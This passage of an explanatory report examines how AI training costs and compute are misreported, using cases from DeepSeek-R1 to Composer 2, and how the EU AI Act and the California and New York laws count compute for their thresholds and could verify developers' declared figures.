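The researchers then trained a comparison model on all 59,000 solutions, which took 394 GPU-hours and gave no substantial improvement. This comparison showed that the small run was enough, but it used more than fifty times as much GPU time. At the rental rate implied by Muennighoff's $20 figure, it would have cost about $1,100.

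Gizmodo ran a similar headline, *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50*, but the article said that nobody could train such a model from scratch for $50.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the unnamed source

Readers can look up what the R1, M1 and s1 figures cover in each model's paper. There is no such paper for the $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the original CNBC sentence, which attributes the figure to an unnamed source.

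A few days later, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered questions on Reddit. According to *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025), he said that the $4.6 million figure was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments. According to zhangxinyue (2025), he said that no single figure could capture the cost, which included failed experiments. Yang did not call the number false or offer another one in either account.

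It is unclear whether the source of the $4.6 million figure meant K2 Thinking or Kimi K2, the earlier model on which K2 Thinking, a reasoning version, is based. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* applied the figure to "the Kimi K2 model".

K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Digital Applied (2026) gives its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. At the speed and GPU rental price of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, that would have cost about $4.8 million, close to the reported figure. The source may therefore have been describing K2's pretraining alone, in which case the figure leaves out the training that turned K2 into K2 Thinking. Moonshot has confirmed that it trained K2 on H800s, the
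same type of chip DeepSeek used for V3, but it hasn't disclosed the GPU-hours, so the match could also be a coincidence.

People drew large conclusions from the number despite this uncertainty. An article from the United Nations University (UNU) used it in a heading, "The $4.6 Million Disruption", and argued that the advantage of more compute was disappearing.

### Composer 2 and its base model

A dispute in March 2026 was about a share of compute rather than a price. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Reports soon followed that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot confirmed this in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026). The question then was how much of the model was Cursor's own work.

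Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, replied in a post on 20 March. Digital Applied quotes him as saying that only about a quarter "of the compute spent on the final model" came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported this as roughly a quarter of the *pretraining*. If that were right, Cursor would have done about three times as much pretraining as Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes two stages, further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning, and the other three quarters in Robinson's figure covers both.

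If K2.5 took at least as much compute as K2, Cursor's own training took at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Nobody outside the company can check this, since Robinson gave a ratio but no figures for FLOP or GPU-hours. He also had a reason to emphasise Cursor's contribution, because his employer was facing questions about whose model it was selling.

Cursor later said that its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, which uses the same base model. If it counted the same way both times, its own training grew from 3 to 5.7 times the compute used to train the base. The next table compares these shares with those of the reasoning models.

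| Model | Share that came from earlier training | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Almost 100% | GPU-hours, partly estimated |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | GPU-hours |
| MiniMax-M1 | At least 87% | GPU-hours, partly estimated |
| Composer 2 | About 25% | Compute, according to Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | About 15% | Compute, according to Cursor |

Leaving out the base model makes R1 look twenty times cheaper than it was, but would lower Composer 2's total by only a quarter. No standard correction exists for derived models, so a reader has to find figures for both the base model and the training added to it. These fractions also leave out the experiments behind the base model, which Cursor didn't have to repeat.

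### The architecture search of 2019

In neural architecture search, a program tries out many model designs and keeps the ones that work best. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell et al., 2019) estimated that one such search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂. Its estimate for training an ordinary set of language-processing models, in the same table, was 39 pounds.

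The table entry for the 284 tonnes was labelled as including architecture search, but many readers took the figure as the footprint of training one AI model. This was an easy mistake because the table's caption described the entries as emissions from "training common NLP models" (NLP is natural language processing).

This reading would have been wrong even if the estimate had been exact. Developers generally run a search once per type of problem, not once per model, according to Patterson and colleagues (2021) in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The search in that estimate produced the Evolved Transformer, which was about 1.3 times faster than the standard Transformer at the same quality, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Google then reused the design for a chatbot called Meena. Patterson and colleagues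 calculate that this reuse alone saved about 15 times the energy the search had used.

The estimate was also far too high for the search itself. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the program tested its designs on a full-size model, but it had used a much smaller one. Patterson and colleagues found that this made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, which would reduce the emissions to about 15 tonnes. For Google, which ran the search in more efficient data centres, they put the overestimate at a factor of 88, which would reduce the emissions to about 3 tonnes. Patterson and several of his co-authors worked at Google, so they had better information about the search than outsiders, but also an interest in a lower number.

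Replacing 284 tonnes with 3 tonnes gives a much better estimate for the search, but it is still wrong to call that figure the footprint of training one model.

### Questions that would have prevented these errors

Researchers can prevent some misreadings by stating what their figures cover. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the steps included in its GPU-hours, from generating answers to choosing the final version of the model. It also gives the cloud provider and date for its price of $2.49 per H100-hour. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) reports that its training runs took at most 768 H100-hours. It names the preliminary experiments left out of that total but doesn't give the compute they used.

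When a source is less clear, the questions in the last column would have caught the errors described above.

| Misleading claim | More accurate version | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 cost $294,000 to train | Turning DeepSeek's existing base model into R1 took about $294,000 of chip time. The base model had taken another $5.6 million. | Did the training start from an existing model, and what did that model cost? |
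| MiniMax-M1's complete training cost $534,700 | The reinforcement learning for M1 cost about $535,000. Earlier stages probably cost several times more. | Which training stages does the developer name next to the figure? |
| Researchers developed a new model for under $50 | Researchers fine-tuned an Alibaba model for about $20 of chip time, using solutions written by a Google model. | Which other models did the developers use, and who paid to train them? |
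| Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train | An unnamed source gave a cost of $4.6 million. Moonshot calls it unofficial, and it is unclear which stages it covers. | Who gave the number, and has the developer confirmed it? |
| A quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from Kimi K2.5 | Cursor says that about a quarter of all the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. | What is the percentage a share of? |
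| Training one AI model emits 284 tonnes of CO₂ | A 2019 paper estimated 284 tonnes for an automated search through many designs. A later paper put the search at about 3 tonnes. | Does the figure cover one run or many, and how large were the models in those runs? |

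## Which compute counts towards legal thresholds

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties, and each has its own rules for counting it. These rules leave out much of what a company spends on a model, but they include some computation that a 6ND estimate of pretraining misses. Readers therefore can't tell from a published training cost whether a model is over a legal threshold, and they can tell from a simple FLOP estimate only when the result is far from the threshold.

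### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't give a compute figure for this category. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The developer of a qualifying model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

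This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Of the smaller models mentioned earlier, EngGPT2 is below the threshold at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and the larger Thomson model is above it at 4.6 × 10²³. Tri-7B, at 9.3 × 10²², is so close that a rough estimate can't show which side it is on.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

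A developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, but it won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. It can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk.

In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to count compute the way the guidelines prescribe.

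### What the Commission counts

The Commission defines training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the higher one, they count cumulative training compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

A model can therefore have two correct totals. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²² FLOP to generate private training data and 9 × 10²² FLOP to train a model on it. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but the total that counts towards the lower threshold is 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is just below that threshold.

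| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
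| Exploratory research, and data-generation experiments that fail | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public data. Oddly, this means a developer could lower its count by publishing the data it generated.

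The biggest difference between the legal count and a company's total compute use is that the legal count excludes research. The Commission leaves out experiments because they affect a model's capabilities only through what researchers learn from them. Ai2 used 82% of its GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family on development, and most of that wouldn't count. A figure for the final runs is therefore closer to the legal count, although it is misleading as the cost of developing a model.

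Sources disagree about distillation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, concludes that a distilled model's compute includes both the original model's compute and the compute used for distillation. This conflicts with the exclusion of parent models. The conclusion may come from another passage in the guidelines, where the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a smaller distilled version is legally the same model as its parent, it could inherit the parent's status regardless of its own FLOP count.

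Developers can estimate compute with either the architecture-based or the hardware-based method. They have to count all operations equally, whatever the precision, and document their assumptions. The estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. When a developer notifies the Commission that a model is over the threshold, it gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it calculated it.

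Developers make the first estimate before the large pretraining run, since they have to allocate chips in advance. If the planned total is over 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the developer has to keep tracking compute during training and after release, because its own later training of the same model adds to the total.

### Models built on someone else's model

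The European Commission normally holds a company that modifies another developer's model responsible as the new model's provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The 26-minute fine-tuning run that produced s1, for example, used far less.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor says the base model accounts for about a quarter of the total compute, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU and the model is general enough to fall under the AI Act, Cursor is its provider.

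Composer 2 may also be over the higher threshold, because cumulative compute includes the training of any parameters the developer starts from. If K2.5 took at least 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the 6ND estimate for K2, Composer 2's total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the same assumptions, Composer 2.5's total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with 15% of that from the base model. Both totals rely on ratios that Cursor published without supporting figures.

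If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. For example, the limit for modifying a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would normally be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is ten times lower if the original developer keeps the training compute secret and nobody can estimate it.

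### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

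| | EU, for systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations counted | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Unpublished synthetic data | Included | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Failed experiments and evaluations | Excluded | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Parent models used for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned in the definition |
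| Permitted error | 30% | None stated in the definition |
| Company size | No test | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |

The US definitions are much shorter, so they leave more room for interpretation. A developer that generated a large amount of private training data could argue that the compute used to generate it wasn't part of a "training run". A regulator could answer that the law lists what the total must include but doesn't rule out counting other compute.

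Models built on other companies' models are also a problem under the US wording, which has no one-third rule to settle such cases. A frontier model's compute total includes the original training run, but the California Legislature defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that adds a little training to someone else's 10²⁶ model may therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

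Whether integer operations count could matter if developers use them to train models, since some chips process integers faster than floating-point numbers. They would clearly count in the US, but the EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule about precision doesn't mention integers.

Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that figure includes all the compute that US states count, those models are below the US threshold, but they could still be well above the EU's.

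#### Tests based on cost

Some earlier bills also had a cost threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of the 2024 bill SB 1047 that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The developer was to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, with no separate cost threshold.

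Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned an expert report, which ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as a major source for SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also began with a $100 million test before lawmakers adopted California's definition. One version of the New York bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million.

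A cost test can exempt smaller developers as computing becomes cheaper, but the same training run can fall above or below the threshold depending on the price used. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At the one-year contract prices that SemiAnalysis found, the run would have cost $119 million in October 2025 and $165 million in March 2026. On Blackwell chips it would take about 28 million hours, which would cost $151 million at the on-demand price of $5.45 per hour but $56 million at the $2 per hour it costs to own and run the chips.

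"Average market price" would rule out the cost of ownership, but wouldn't settle whether to use on-demand or contract prices. Cost also depends on efficiency, so a developer with low utilisation could fall under the law while a more efficient competitor with the same model did not. SB 53's revenue test avoids these problems, since revenue doesn't depend on how chip-hours are priced.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% below the line

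Counting rules can determine whether a model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro crosses a legal threshold. As calculated earlier, 6ND gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports. That is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3%, below the EU's threshold. Using the model's 1.6 trillion total parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would wrongly put it above even the US thresholds. The Commission defines the parameter count in this formula as the total, but offers the formula only for some dense models.

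Rounding alone doesn't close the gap. If the true numbers were 49.5 billion and 33.5 trillion, the result would be 9.95 × 10²⁴.

#### What 6ND misses in pretraining

Attention alone could close the gap. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that use 512-number vectors. In one layer, comparing a token with one earlier entry and using the result takes 4 × 128 × 512, or about 262,000 operations. Training triples that to about 786,000. Every layer compares each token with the 128 tokens before it, which adds 6.1 × 10⁹ operations per token across all 61 layers, or about 2% of 6N.

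About half the layers also compare the token with compressed entries, each standing for four earlier tokens. If a text has 4,096 tokens, the length DeepSeek used at the start of training, this adds another 4% on average. Many documents are shorter, and DeepSeek prevented the model from comparing tokens across documents, so the addition for this phase is probably between 2% and 6%. Later phases used texts of up to a million tokens, which take more compute.

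V4 also keeps V3's extra module for predicting one token further ahead, which adds about 3.5% to the count if the 49 billion parameters don't already include it. The count falls by about 2% if the 49 billion include the token lookup table, which needs no arithmetic. Before accounting for the longer texts, pretraining therefore comes to roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 6ND estimate is at the bottom of this range, most of which is above the threshold.

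#### What post-training could add

The next table shows how much of each kind of computation would be enough to close the 3 × 10²³ gap on its own.

| Computation | Does it count in the EU? | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the final model | Yes | 760 billion tokens, if training uses all of them |
| Distillation from one teacher of the same size | Yes, except the teacher's own training | 610 billion tokens |
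| Generating private synthetic text with a model of the same size | Yes, including discarded text | 3 trillion tokens |
| Repeating steps after going back to a saved version | Unclear | 3% of the run |
| Training specialist models as teachers | Probably not | – |

The first figure uses 8N operations per token, as explained earlier for reinforcement learning. In V4's form of distillation, the final model generates the text (2N), a teacher calculates the probability that it would have generated the same text (2N), and the final model trains on the difference (6N), for a total of 10N. The Commission excludes training parent models but not running them, so the teacher's 2N should count under the general rule.

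The figure of three trillion tokens of synthetic text includes text the developer discards. If DeepSeek kept one sample in ten, the remaining text would make up less than 1% of the training data. If DeepSeek published that text, the compute used for generation would not count towards the legal threshold.

DeepSeek used specialist models as teachers for V4, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage in the main pipeline of V3.2, the previous model. Reinforcement learning on the final model counts towards the threshold, but training parent models, such as these teachers, doesn't. The change may therefore have moved a large amount of compute out of the legal total, though there is no sign that DeepSeek made it for this reason.

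A regulator could challenge that exclusion because the specialists started from V4's own base model, and the Commission regards a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. But the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to cover this situation. If the specialists' training did count, it could easily be enough. R1's post-training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's whole training, and V4 has more than ten specialists.

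V4-Pro's cumulative compute is more likely above 10²⁵ FLOP than below it, but the published numbers aren't enough to be sure. The answer affects both the systemic-risk duties and the Act's open-source exemption. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

### Why accuracy matters most near a threshold

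A rough estimate is enough to tell whether a model far from the threshold is above or below it. Llama 3.1 405B is over 10²⁵ FLOP whether its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ or 4.5 × 10²⁵, and DeepSeek-V3 would still be below the threshold if its figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ were off by a factor of two.

The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so an acceptable estimate near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may not show whether a model is over it. The true figure could be just over the threshold if a developer reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or just under it if the developer reports 1.4 × 10²⁵. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold, but a 30% error would put the true figure at 1.26 × 10²⁵. The annex on training compute doesn't say what a developer should do when its margin of error includes the threshold.

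The number of models in this band depends on how many developers train at that scale. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, about one in seven would fall between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For outside estimates, which can be off by a factor of two, the doubtful range would widen to between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and include about 30% of the models.

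The number of models above the EU threshold is hard to predict. Using Epoch AI's data, Erben and colleagues projected the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their results ranged from 25 to 2,007. Epoch AI's own list had 33 models in mid-2025. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, so the US thresholds may soon cover about as many models as the EU's did in 2025.

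As the largest training runs grow, the EU's threshold also falls further behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest run is only a tenth of the new largest run's compute about a year and a half later. It then no longer separates the leaders from everyone else, and smaller developers have to work out exactly how their models' compute compares with it.

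### How the outside experts would count

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but their proposals differ from the Commission's guidelines in several ways. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, to explain the second part of the test. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. They count the search as well because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

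They would not count compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could also use, even if the data is private. A developer can buy such data instead of generating it, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether a text is synthetic. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, because one of the Act's explanatory recitals lists synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute. Their rule is easier to apply than the Commission's but further from the text of the law.

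| Question | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private, reusable synthetic data | Count it | Leave it out |
| Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP combined as experts in a new model | Add them, giving 10²⁶ | Use the largest, giving 10²⁵ |
| Minor stages of training | No separate exemption | No detailed tracking if together they are under 20% of the total |
| Method | Either one | Both, then an average |
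| Threshold | 10²⁵ | Raise it to 10²⁶ |

Counting only the largest model's compute instead of the sum reflects the view that combining models doesn't add their abilities together. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they have seen no evidence of it. They are also not entirely consistent, because they would add up the compute used for separately specialised models when a developer averages their parameters, counting any shared base model once.

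The 20% exemption would matter a great deal for V4-Pro. If post-training took less than a fifth of the total compute, DeepSeek could leave it out of its detailed accounts unless a regulator asked. Erben and colleagues defend the exemption because thresholds are ten times apart, so counting 4 × 10²⁵ instead of 2 × 10²⁵ makes little difference. That holds for a model at 2 × 10²⁵, but a small addition could push a model at 9.7 × 10²⁴ over the 10²⁵ threshold.

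The choice of average can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. The study recommends a geometric mean of the two estimates in its main text but a harmonic mean in its annex. If the estimates were 8.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean would be just over 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean would be 9.8 × 10²⁴.

Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would put V4-Pro well below it under any of these rules. The EU threshold would also match those in California and New York, but other models would then be close to it.

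### Is compute a good test?

Lawmakers base thresholds on compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do, and because they can apply it before anyone has tested the model.

Erben and colleagues, who include Lennart Heim, build on a 2024 paper in which Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that a compute threshold should pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what their developers have to do. Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, but not how the model will score on benchmarks. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

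The evidence that compute tracks general ability is strong. Erben and colleagues show an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs led to better predictions of the next token. But they note that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single one. This is a weakness because a regulator may worry most about one specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

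Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made a broader objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at a given scale. GPT-5 is a later example of this problem, since it was better than GPT-4.5 but very likely took less compute to train.

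#### Efficiency

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, developers could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, far below the EU's threshold.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model with 8 to 16 billion active parameters that, in DeepSeek's own tests, performs about as well as V4-Pro's base model, which has 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both models on the same number of tokens, pretraining the smaller one took between a sixth and a third as much compute. V4-Pro may be over the EU's threshold, but on these figures the smaller model would almost certainly be under it.

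Supporters reply that the leading developers benefit from the same improvements and use them to train even better models. A high threshold can then cover the first models to reach a new ability, even if it misses models that do so later. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Whether this reply works depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold would have to rise four- or fivefold a year to keep up with the frontier, but fall by about two thirds a year to catch every model with a given ability, so no single number can do both. The case for compute thresholds is good if regulators want early warning about new abilities, but much weaker if they want to control abilities that are already spreading.

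Even when the aim is to identify the most advanced models, thresholds can miss some that are close to the frontier. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models. Its training compute is nevertheless about a tenth of the California and New York thresholds.

#### Distillation and cheap post-training

Distillation makes this problem worse, because the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model that the smaller "student" model learns from. The reason is practical, because a developer may not know how much compute the teacher took, especially if another company trained it, and it is hard to say what share of that compute benefited the student.

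Other kinds of post-training can change a model's abilities with very little compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of training Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the base model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite a study in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute.

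They answer that such gains are often narrow and that a model seems to need enough pretraining before these techniques work well. The small mathematics models, for example, don't reason as flexibly across subjects as large models do. This supports using a threshold as a rough minimum for broad ability, but it doesn't show that every model below the threshold is harmless.

#### Compute spent when the model is used

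A reasoning model can improve its answers by working on them for longer, and none of that computation is training compute. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks with a larger thinking budget. Two models on opposite sides of a threshold could therefore perform equally well on such tasks.

Unlike training compute, this extra computation must be repeated for every answer, which limits how widely people can use it. That limit offers little protection if a single answer could do serious harm, but the law doesn't have to rely on compute alone. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or impact.

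Lawmakers can also change the thresholds. The Commission can adjust the EU's by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, starting by January 2027. It must consider how simple the definition is, whether developers can tell in advance if it applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

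## How an authority could verify a declared figure

Compute thresholds rely on figures that developers calculate themselves, mostly from records that nobody else can see. An authority that wants to check them must test whether declared amounts are correct and also find large training runs that nobody declared. These tasks need different evidence. A second calculation can expose a false declaration, but only if the developer reported the run. Satellite images of data centres can show who would be able to train a large model in secret, though they don't show how many FLOP anyone used.

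### What developers have to hand over

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for this documentation at any time. If a model's training compute reaches or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must also notify the Commission and include supporting evidence.

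The Act doesn't specify what that evidence should be. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the expected utilisation, the estimation method with its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a schedule. Developers have firm values for these only shortly before training. Three to twelve months ahead, they know roughly how large the model will be and how much compute they could use at most. Two to six weeks ahead, they narrow the estimate with small test runs, and in the last two weeks they commit the chips. A plan filed in those last two weeks is also useful after training, because the developer wrote it before knowing the final total.

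For an open model close to the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open-source exemption from this documentation depends on the same number that the documentation would help to check. The Commission can get around this because it may also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

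### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a provider also risks a fine for giving incomplete or misleading information, which would include a false compute figure.

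If the documents aren't enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, they can request access to the model through an API (a connection for other software) or to its source code. For a compute check, experts with enough access could count the active parameters and see which number format the training code used, but they would need the developer's logs to find out how many tokens the model had processed in training, because they couldn't determine this from the finished model.

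The EU's AI Office has few people available to check declared figures. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission wants to add 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. These teams also deal with copyright, cybersecurity and serious incidents, so they can spend only a small part of their time on compute. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

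The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said they covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of released models and copyright. She didn't mention training compute, but the requests may still have touched on it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* concludes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, which include compute.

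Further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in November concerned safety incidents. In an open letter, The Future Society and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Comparing estimates

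The least intrusive check is to calculate the same total in several ways. The AI Office can already request the documents it would need to do this. Suppose a developer declares that it used 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, which is below the EU's higher threshold. The developer reports 50 billion active parameters, 26.7 trillion tokens, and 57 days of training on 4,096 H100s at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format. The data centre's electricity records show that the cluster used 13 gigawatt-hours over the same period.

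| Evidence | GPU-hours | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | – | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips, time and utilisation | 5.6 million | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Electricity, at 1,380 watts per chip | 9.4 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Electricity, at 1,700 watts per chip | 7.6 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The two wattages differ because Epoch AI has used different allowances for servers and cooling in H100 data centres. At either wattage, the cluster used more electricity than the declared run should have needed, and the estimated compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips probably drew less than their maximum power, in which case the same electricity would account for even more GPU-hours.

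This would give the AI Office a specific reason to ask what the chips were doing in the extra hours, but it wouldn't show that the developer lied. The cluster may also have run experiments or served customers, or it may have lost time to failures while still drawing power.

An authority could reasonably demand an explanation when two estimates of a developer's training compute differ by more than a factor of about 1.9. A developer has its own logs and must estimate its compute to within 30%, so two estimates that both meet this standard can differ by at most 1.3 / 0.7. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That factor of two comes from outsiders who often had to guess an input, and a tenfold margin is far too wide near a threshold. For this developer, the gap would reach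 a factor of ten only if the hardware records implied 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the threshold.

As with DeepSeek-V3, agreement between estimates proves only that the developer's numbers are consistent with each other, so the method cannot detect records that have all been falsified to match.

#### Energy records

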